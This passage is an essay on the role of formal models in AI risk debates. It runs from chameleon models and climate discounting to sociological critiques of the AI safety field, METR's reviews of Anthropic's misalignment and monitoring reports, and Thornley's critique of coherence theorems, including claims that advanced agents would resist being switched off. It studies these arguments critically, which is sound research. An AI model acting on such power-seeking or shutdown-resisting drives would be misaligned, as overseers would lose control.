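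One of Pfleiderer's targets was a 2013 model by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, in which banks do best by funding themselves almost entirely with debt. The banks in the model can manage their risks so well that the debt is always safe. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had good reason to doubt that assumption, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

Pfleiderer proposes checking a model's assumptions against what people already know. The blog post *カメレオン* (himaginary, 2014) quotes his conclusion that "we should not ignore or dismiss important background knowledge" when using a model to understand the economy. Logical correctness may be reason enough to keep a model, but anyone who uses it to advise a government should first check the assumptions that the advice depends on. A false assumption is harmless and should pass the check if a more realistic one would lead to the same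 advice.

The filter conflicts with the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that theories should be judged by their predictions. In his example, the theory that an expert billiard player calculates all the angles is good if it predicts the player's shots, even though no calculation takes place. Anyone can test that theory by watching the player's shots. When nobody has tested a model's predictions, the realism of its assumptions may be the only evidence available.

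Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object that economists should test doubtful models rigorously against data instead of filtering them out in advance. This is good advice for a model of inflation, which economists can check against new figures every month. Nobody has data on civilisations that built superintelligent machines, so people have to rely more on the filter when they judge models of AI risk. The filter also works less well for these models, because it relies on background knowledge about what such machines would be like, and people disagree about that.

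### The climate precedent

Integrated assessment models, which economists use to study climate change, have revealed one disputed premise and obscured another. They join a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. Emissions warm the planet, warming reduces output, and economists compare that loss with the cost of cutting emissions. Much of the loss comes decades or centuries later, so the result depends heavily on how much a future dollar counts today.

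The usual way to decide this is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate, the percentage by which a dollar's value falls for each year of delay. The first term, δ, is the part of that fall due to delay alone. Consumption per person grows at the rate *g*, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Damage of *D* dollars in *t* years counts as *D*/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> dollars today.

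In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, called for deep cuts in emissions straight away. William Nordhaus of Yale, who built DICE, the best-known of these models, recommended modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. Their inputs were roughly as follows:

| | δ | η | *g* | *r* | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
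| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Stern's inputs give the same damage more than 50 times as much weight as DICE's do. The actual gap is somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the discount rate in DICE falls over time as growth slows.

Anyone with a calculator can find out which input matters most by changing one at a time. Replacing Stern's growth rate with Nordhaus's cuts the $249,000 to about $125,000. Replacing η instead cuts it to about $70,000, and replacing δ alone cuts it to about $63,000. Better forecasts could help settle the growth rate, but δ is largely an ethical question. Stern saw no reason to value people's wellbeing less because they were born later, and set δ above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that *r* would match the returns people earn on investments.

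When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into DICE, the model's optimal carbon tax for 2015 rose about tenfold. The two economists, who had given opposite advice, could therefore trace most of their disagreement to one line of algebra, and philosophers who had never run a climate model could join the argument about δ. This is a strong example of Rodrik's point that models show people what they disagree about.

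The Ramsey rule converts the million dollars of damage into today's money, but the million comes from the damage function, an equation that turns degrees of warming into lost output. In DICE the share of output lost at *T* degrees was roughly 1 − 1/(1 + 0.0024*T*²). In 2012 the economist Martin Weitzman added a term that makes losses climb steeply at high temperatures. At 2 degrees of warming both curves give a loss of about 1%. At 6 degrees the DICE curve gives 8% and Weitzman's gives 50%, a figure he had simply picked as a plausible alternative. The world has warmed by less than 2 degrees, so no one can use past records to check which curve is right. The blogger titotal later criticised the AI 2027 forecast for its choice of growth curve.

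In a 2013 paper, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck asked what we can learn about climate policy from the models. His answer, which opens the abstract, was "Very little." He called the damage functions "completely ad hoc" and argued that modellers had more or less made them up, with almost no data to support either the shape of the curve or its numbers. He wrote that the models create an illusion of precision and are least informative about catastrophic warming, which matters most. By then the American government was using the average of three such models in its regulations. In 2010 that average had put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $21.

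Modellers acknowledged that the evidence was thin. In his manual for the 2013 version of DICE, Nordhaus warned that he had fitted the damage function to warming of up to 3 degrees, and that hardly any estimates existed beyond that. He had also added 25% to the damage to cover harms that the studies left out. The premise was in print, but people who heard only the price of a tonne of carbon would not have come across it.

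Other defenders, including Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock in 2017, wanted to repair the models and keep using them, because regulators need some estimate of the damage. Pindyck proposed asking experts how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Their answers would also be guesses, but readers would recognize them as guesses.

The repairs took about a decade. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted new damage functions, based on studies of heat deaths, harvests, energy use and rising seas, and put the damage at about $190 a tonne of carbon dioxide. Some of the increase over earlier estimates came from a lower discount rate. Researchers could do those studies because they could compare records from hot and cool years.

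### A checklist

Romer, Pfleiderer and Pindyck suggest four questions to ask about any formal argument.

1. What exactly follows from the assumptions? Write the conclusion out with every "if" in front of it.
2. What do the authors assert only in words? Compare the abstract with the theorem, and look closely at words such as "equivalent" and "bounded".
3. Which assumption carries the result? Change the assumptions one at a time, including the shapes of the curves, and see when the conclusion fails.
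4. Do the authors, or the people who cite them, retreat when someone questions that assumption? Compare what they tell critics with what they tell everyone else.

Rubi Hudson's model, in which an AI can kill its trading partners, holds up fairly well against this criticism. In the equations the killer is consumer 1, and only the accompanying text identifies it as a superintelligent AI. The result depends on the option to kill being costless, and it disappears if killing costs the AI more than it gains. Hudson was open about that option from the start and so had no need to retreat. Someone who cited the theorem as proof that AI will kill us all, without mentioning the option, would be using it as a chameleon model, one whose conclusions are applied to the real world without scrutiny of its assumptions.

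## The view that models decide whose objections count

A critic who finds a weak assumption in a model still has to get somebody to listen. Sociologists and historians who study the use of numbers have mostly been interested in who gets heard. In their view, a model gives authority to the people who can build and read it, at the expense of everyone else, whether or not the model is sound.

### Why experts turn to numbers

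The historian Theodore Porter gave the best-known account in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter argues that experts turn to strict, public rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Experts whose standing is secure can rely on their own judgement, but those who face hostile politicians or rival agencies need a procedure that looks the same whoever carries it out.

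Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways, electricity companies and other government departments fought the Corps over particular rivers, which forced its engineers to spell out what they had counted. By 1950 federal agencies had drafted common rules for these calculations. French state engineers in the nineteenth century also knew how to weigh costs and benefits, but they belonged to an elite that few outsiders dared to question, and they relied much more on their own discretion. In 1853 British actuaries, similarly confident of their position, told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an actuary's judgement about whether an insurance company was sound.

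These rules help some objectors much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam costs $10 million and the Corps claims benefits of $11 million, including $2 million for people's enjoyment of boating on the lake. A railway company can stop the dam by getting the boating benefit struck out, which lowers the total to $9 million. A farmer whose family has worked the valley for a century can object too, but the calculation counts only the market price of the farm.

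Porter's thesis fits part of the history of AI risk. Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in prose, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who worked at a nonprofit with much less academic standing, proved theorems to support the same idea. Thorstad's explanation, that theorists turned to proofs because informal arguments had left opponents unconvinced, is close to Porter's. The thesis fits Turner and colleagues less well, because they presented their work at a machine-learning conference, where researchers routinely write proofs whether or not they are under suspicion.

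### Who trusts a model most

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers who designed guidance systems for American nuclear missiles, and asked who believed the official accuracy figures. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that it is an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most. The engineers had doubts because they knew how the figures were produced. People who relied on the missiles without building them, such as the officials running the programme, had fewer doubts. The strongest doubts came from people committed to an alternative, such as Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who favoured bombers and complained that nobody had tested the missiles properly.

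On a graph of uncertainty against distance from a model's makers, uncertainty is fairly high for the makers, dips for the users and rises steeply for the opponents. The dip is called the certainty trough. If this pattern is common, the people who quote a model in public will often be surer of it than the people who made it.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen amended this picture in 2005 after interviewing climate modellers and watching them work. MacKenzie's diagram treats the makers of a technology as the best judges of its accuracy, but Lahsen found that modellers were sometimes worse than certain users at spotting their models' shortcomings, partly because their careers depended on the models. It was also hard to say who counted as a maker, because many groups contribute to a climate model and a scientist who wrote one part of the code uses the rest much as an outsider would.

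Nobody has measured a certainty trough for AI risk, though there are hints of one. The AI 2027 forecasters posted a notice about how much their forecast relied on intuition, but someone who shares only a chart from it leaves out that notice. If Lahsen is right, the model makers' own caveats won't be enough, and the most useful critics may be people who know the subject in a different way. For a theorem about ideal agents, those critics might be engineers who train AI systems every day, even if they have never proved anything about them.

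### Who decides which assumptions are acceptable

Every model contains false assumptions, so somebody has to decide which ones are acceptable. In a 2006 study of mathematical economists, *Marketing Models*, the sociologists Yuval Yonay and Daniel Breslau found that economists care whether a model resembles reality, but judge the resemblance by the conventions of their discipline. An economist can assume that people maximise utility without defending it, because thousands of earlier papers have done so, but has to justify assuming anything else. Newcomers learn these conventions in seminars and from referees, so outsiders can't easily tell which objections will sound naive.

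A discipline's standing affects whether others adopt its conventions. In *The Superiority of Economists* (2015), Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan compared citations between leading journals. They found that articles in the main American political science journal cited the top 25 economics journals more than five times as often as articles in the main economics journal cited the top 25 political science journals. They also report a survey of American professors in which most economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline. In the other social sciences, most professors who gave an opinion agreed.

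The citation counts show that it is harder for objections from outside economics to get economists' attention, and Wright's data on the steep hierarchy within the profession suggest that the same is true of some objections from inside. The counts can't show that economists ignore good objections, because political scientists may have found more to use in economics than economists found in political science.

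### The charge against AI safety

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar complaint about the study of existential risk. They argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which ties the study of human extinction to a moral outlook most people don't share, in which extinction is so bad because a vast technological future would be lost. They also say this approach neglects what other disciplines know about assessing risk. They want researchers to study how extinction might happen separately from the ethics of the far future, to bring in people with other backgrounds, and to put policy recommendations through a democratic process.

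Cremer also described how the paper came about in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had urged the two not to publish, and that some feared the paper would cost them funding. This is one side's account of private conversations. The post started a long debate among the people it criticised, so the two got a hearing there, whatever happened beforehand.

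*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, gives a sociological account of how the field's ideas spread through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A newcomer could in principle read a forum, take a job on its advice, and then enter a competition whose judges had joined the field the same way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities, and so avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

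Others object to how the field draws its boundaries. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led science policy at the White House, argue that no group of experts, and especially not technologists alone, should decide for everyone "what risks count, what harms matter". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found that researchers often talk as though the field were about catastrophes from future systems, which pushes work on bias or privacy to the margins. They think a simpler definition is better, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. That definition would let almost anybody into the field.

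Most of this evidence is about a community, and little of it isolates the effect of mathematics. A scholar who annoyed the main funder would have trouble even in a field that used no mathematics. But some complaints are about the mathematics itself. One critic of the power-seeking theorems has objected that a reader must absorb some 20 definitions before reaching the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested that people may need to do homework problems before they can see why the coherence argument is compelling. To show that mathematics shuts people out, researchers have to compare how readers respond to a text with equations and to one without.

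### What equations do to readers

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports an online experiment with 200 people who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each of them rated the quality of the research described in two real abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence came from another paper and had nothing to do with either piece of research. Washington Monthly reported that it described a mathematical model, with an equation, that "is developed to describe sequential effects".

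If the sentence had no effect, about half of the readers should have preferred the abstract that contained it. About 62% of readers with degrees in the humanities and social sciences preferred that abstract, compared with about 46% of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, who were better able to check the sentence.

This was a small test of first impressions. The readers had two abstracts and no reason to study either closely, and Eriksson did not ask whether they would have hesitated to criticise the research. Readers impressed by a single equation might also stop being impressed after three pages of equations.

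A study of biology papers gives some support to this view. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson, of the University of Bristol, counted the equations in 649 papers published in three leading ecology and evolution journals in 1998, and how often other scientists later cited each paper. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations, and the most mathematical papers got about half as many citations as those with little or no mathematics, according to The Aperiodical. Most of the drop was in citations from papers that contained no theory of their own. Other theorists cited long, equation-heavy papers slightly more often than average.

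Fawcett and Higginson could not randomly assign equations to papers, so something other than the equations may explain the pattern. Mathematical papers might deal with narrower questions, for instance. But equations in an appendix made no difference to citations, which is hard to explain if subject matter was the whole problem.

The two findings are compatible. A reader who can't follow an equation may trust it when it fills one line of an abstract and stop reading when it fills a page. Either way, that reader won't raise an objection. An author who wanted to avoid criticism could therefore put one impressive formula in the summary and the rest of the math in an appendix.

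The University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details* says the ideal solution is to add text that carefully explains the assumptions. The authors expected journals to resist because space is short, and thought that moving some equations to an appendix might be the most practical option. An appendix would help with citations but might not help with criticism, since the assumptions are often stated alongside the equations.

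### Who knows the vocabulary

Prose full of unfamiliar terms can also shut people out. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than one in ten worked on AI safety.

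| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than the supervisor) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% |
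| Markov random fields, an advanced one | 41% |

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had "heard of" it, but many more had heard the phrase without knowing much about it.

People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

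Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, but the survey can't establish this. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included about ten safety researchers at most, who were well read in the subject and very worried, and most of them came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. Those who replied may also have been more interested in AI safety than the nine in ten who didn't.

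One part of the survey is evidence against the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle. Each participant read one of four short texts, including an argument for concern by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, and a magazine article that didn't mention the risk. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. If the experts had lacked only information, their opinions might have changed more, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

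The survey also shows that people can judge the claim without knowing the jargon. While 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means. A researcher who dismissed everyone unfamiliar with it would be ignoring most AI experts, including many who agree with the claim. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about the harder machine-learning concepts.

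### The case for specialists

Defenders of specialised methods reply that some subjects are difficult, and that leaving out the mathematics wouldn't make them easier. Nakul Chitnis and Thomas Smith, who work on the epidemiology of infectious disease, made this argument in a letter about Fawcett and Higginson's paper, writing that readers should make their own effort to understand the theory (Chitnis and Smith, 2012). Someone who objects to a model of malaria without learning how it works will mostly waste the modellers' time.

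The reply is fair about the derivation, because democratic participation cannot settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms. It is weaker for the bridge premise, where a different specialist may know more than the modeller, and weaker still for relevance, which voters can also judge.

Outsiders have also gained a say in very technical disputes. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists objected to the design of drug trials, which often gave some dying patients a placebo and barred anyone who was taking other medicines. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes how some of them taught themselves virology and statistics, argued with the researchers in technical terms, and won seats on the committees that planned the trials. Some rules on who could take part were relaxed as a result.

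But the activists had a good point before they learned any statistics, and it took them years of study to get it accepted. Those who studied also drifted apart from those who hadn't. An outsider who can spend several years becoming an insider will probably be heard in AI safety as well, but that doesn't help someone who has one good objection and works in another field.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

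In 2026 several disputes about AI risk depended on who was allowed to see a company's data rather than on mathematics. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risk of catastrophe from its own systems. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument about misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on aims their makers didn't intend, as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", and four further claims support it.

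This isn't a formal model, because its probabilities are phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" that a reader can't multiply. But a critic can still point to the exact claim that seems wrong, which is the advantage Krugman and Rodrik see in models. The critic needs evidence from inside the company to show that the claim is wrong.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access to the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them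 to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even an expert could not have found those examples by reasoning from the public version alone. The reviewers were limited too, since they had only the report, without the broader access that Anthropic has since promised evaluators. Anthropic also had the right to redact their review or block its publication. Anthropic did neither, and according to Jurkovic and colleagues, its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

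Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study made with much more access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI systems that improve their successors could make progress very fast. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where its conclusions depended on hidden evidence, and it listed the important items it couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists might have helped choose between them if they had seen the evidence.

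In late November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White summarised the main finding, that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter under the same title, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to keep the report from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. An elected politician has as much standing as anyone to ask whether a risk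 is acceptable, but Byrne could not see the evidence needed to answer that question.

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of AI timelines came with a public spreadsheet, now works on investigations at METR and has argued for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that scientists outside the companies have less to gain from going faster than company employees do, but struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards because of a "massive information asymmetry". Cotra argues that these scientists should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra concedes that METR doesn't fully meet this standard; in an earlier investigation, it described its methods but didn't release its prompts or code.

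Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, thinks the wrong people are getting access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* answers its title question "No." METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take away METR's access at any time.

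METR's record shows more independence than this suggests. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. METR disagreed again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Gyges is still right that all this depends on Anthropic's permission. A regulator with a legal right to the data could keep disagreeing even if the company no longer wanted it to.

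### Proofs that anyone can check

Access to evidence has become a bigger obstacle, but mathematics is now easier to check because AI systems can write proofs in languages such as Lean. Someone who suspected a mistake in a theorem about power-seeking used to need years of training or a mathematician's help. Now they can ask an AI system to write the theorem in Lean, delete an assumption, and look for a proof or a counterexample without it. This removes much of the advantage that mathematically trained people have had in disputes over derivations.

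The critic still has to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement, as the error in Li's continuity axiom shows. A theorem might define "power" as the number of states an agent can reach, and a reader has to decide whether that is what people mean by the word. Most people could judge this if someone put the definition into plain English, and an AI system can help with that too.

Checking the proof does not test the bridge premise, which links the formal model to real systems. A sceptic might confirm in an afternoon a theorem that agents with optimal policies avoid being shut down, but would still want to know whether the systems companies train behave like those agents. Some of the best evidence would come from observing the newest models in use inside the companies, and the sceptic would need the companies' permission to see it.

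Proofs that are easy to produce could also worsen the problem Eriksson studied. A theorem proved this way can accurately be called "machine-checked", which makes the label harder to dismiss than a nonsense equation. Readers may assume that the claim about real AI systems has been checked too. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to rerun Eriksson's experiment with the words "machine-checked" in place of the equation.

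## Do theorems about rational choice show how advanced AI will behave?

Omohundro put forward the coherence argument in 2007, and for about fifteen years writers on AI safety cited theorems in its support. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up those theorems and reported, in *There are no coherence theorems* (posted as EJT), that none of them establishes what people had cited it for.

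Thornley sets out the coherence argument roughly like this:

1. According to certain theorems, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People who accept the conclusion usually add that such agents would want resources and resist being switched off.

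Eliezer Yudkowsky has given the best-known version of the argument that theorems about rational choice show how advanced AI will behave. In an essay that Thornley quotes, he describes a large family of theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He argues that an agent that isn't visibly hurting itself will look like an expected-utility maximiser, and that no rival theory has as many theorems supporting it. Many theorems are more persuasive than one, provided that each really does support expected-utility maximisation.

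### A penny a trade

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C and $10. It pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. After 333 rounds it has C and one cent. It could have refused every offer and kept C and the $10, so it followed a dominated strategy. Philosophers call this a money pump.

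Even this simple money pump needs a premise about what the agent wants. Thornley imagines someone who pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla again. The person has wasted their money if they care only about flavours, but not if they enjoy that particular sequence of swaps.

The money pump also doesn't establish transitivity, because it rules out only cyclic preferences. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C without ranking A against C. One reader tried to pump that agent too, by offering it A or C and, if it took C, charging it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. The agent would end up with A, but two cents poorer than if it had taken A at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that knew which offers were coming would take A immediately.

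The reader then pointed out that, oddly, this agent would pay a penny for A at the start just to avoid the later offers, although without those offers it might have taken C. Thornley was inclined to call that irrational, but noted that the agent still never ends up with less than it could have had. Thornley also admitted becoming less sure that an advanced AI would know its trades in advance. If it wouldn't, the reader's money pump may give some reason to expect transitive preferences.

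### When an agent can't rank two things

Incomplete preferences are a harder case. An agent that is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will choose either, but if one pile gains a dollar, it will take that one. Thornley contrasts this with someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and who may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out.

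In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but can't rank the album against either. It starts with the egg and the dollar. Someone offers the album in exchange, and the agent may accept because it has no preference against the swap. Someone then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. It now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

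Thornley blocks the money pump with a rule that the agent never chooses something strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar for the album therefore refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. Refusing doesn't leave the agent worse off by its own preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

The rule could force the agent to take an option it likes less only if it excluded one option for being worse than A and the remaining option were even worse. Both options would then be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

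A reader pointed out a problem with the rule. If an agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better and then loses, the rule would stop it from accepting something slightly worse than X, even if that were much better than what the gamble left it with. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down X.

The rule is also only backward-looking. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A-plus, which is the egg and two dollars. It might decline the first swap and end up with A when it could have had A-plus. Thornley raises this case against a different rule, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for things it strictly prefers. An agent can avoid the loss, while keeping its incomplete preferences, by comparing whole plans before it starts. It prefers the plan that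 ends in A-plus to the plan that ends in A, so it rules out the second, picks any remaining plan and sticks to it.

### What the cited theorems cover

Completeness matters so much because an agent without it can't count as an expected-utility maximiser, however well it performs. The theorems people cited either assume completeness or are about something else.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't supply the first premise |
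|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | An agent acts as if maximising expected utility if and only if it satisfies the four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | It doesn't mention them either |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets can guarantee an agent a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They restrict beliefs and leave preferences alone |
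| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It also concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The last row comes closest, and anyone who already accepts completeness and transitivity can use it. But those two axioms are much of what the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

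In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four axioms. Thornley notes that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The argument for completeness, in turn, assumes that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on options that are no longer available. That might be true of rationality, but the coherence argument requires the prediction that an advanced AI's choices won't depend on what it turned down earlier. An engineer could make that prediction false by giving the AI a memory and Thornley's rule.

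### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the post seemed wrong and that its title certainly was. He argued that the theorems exist and are relevant to whether agents are coherent. He compared the title to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting just because the assumptions of the most famous one don't always hold. Thornley answered that people could use the phrase "coherence theorem" for whatever they liked, but the first premise would still be false. Habryka was right that the title led to an argument about words, which took up much of the thread.

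Habryka also thought that hardly anybody held the view Thornley was attacking, since a very powerful AI could obviously break the axioms in some tiny way that never came up. Thornley replied that the target was a much weaker claim, that every agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Even this weaker claim is false if the rule works.

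Yudkowsky offered to complete the proof. He would use the penny-a-trade pump to establish transitivity. For completeness, he would swap any two goods the agent couldn't rank in whichever direction helped the pump, adding, "I don't expect you'll be objecting, right?" The complete class theorem would then finish the proof from those two axioms. Thornley pointed out that an agent following the rule would object.

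Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future but is neither coherent nor dominated. Thornley answered that the comparison was wrong because we can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. Asked to be more concrete, Thornley described an arbitrarily powerful agent with a preference gap between A and B, but gave no example of its behaviour.

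Another participant came closer, with the example of an agent that prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first basket has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. If the agent has three apples and two bananas, it may swap them for two apples and three bananas. After that, under Thornley's rule, it won't accept three apples and one banana. Participants asked more than once how such an agent would lose out, and nobody in the thread constructed a money pump that would exploit it.

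A stronger objection is that an agent following the rule builds up commitments. Once it has turned down A for B, it has to act as if it preferred B to A-minus, and after enough choices it may act as if it could rank everything. Thornley accepted this but replied that it might take a very long time or never happen, because turning down A for B doesn't commit the agent to any choice between B and A-plus. Even so, an AI with a long history could come to look like an expected-utility maximiser whose apparent goals depend partly on the order in which people made it offers.

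### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah made a separate objection in 2018, that we may learn nothing from the conclusion even if it is true. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) shows that the same trick works for someone who pays a penny each time to go from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple. That person also maximises expected utility if we suppose that they wanted a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

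In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can still make some kinds more likely. Grace also argues that an agent doesn't necessarily have a utility function just because an observer can invent one that fits its behaviour.

Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $2 to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening, so it pays $6 for something it could have had for $5. If the program wants its owner to have a gym and more money, it is wasting $52 a year, though someone could instead interpret its choices as a liking for talking to gym salespeople. If it is waste, the program or its makers have a reason to fix it. Grace expects such fixes to make AI systems more goal-directed on average, because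 a system that stops working against itself gets more done.

The claim is that AI systems face pressure toward coherent choices, but Grace says nobody knows how strong that pressure is. Humans still make incoherent choices after hundreds of thousands of years under it. Coherence arguments may not apply to a system with nothing inside it that resembles preferences.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar position. He argues that an AI would gain fairly little from being immune to money pumps, because fraudsters usually take people's money by lying to them, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against lies. Immunity can also take a lot of effort to achieve. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, as Grace also pointed out in 2022, and developers could put the same effort into making the AI better at something else, such as reasoning about financial markets.

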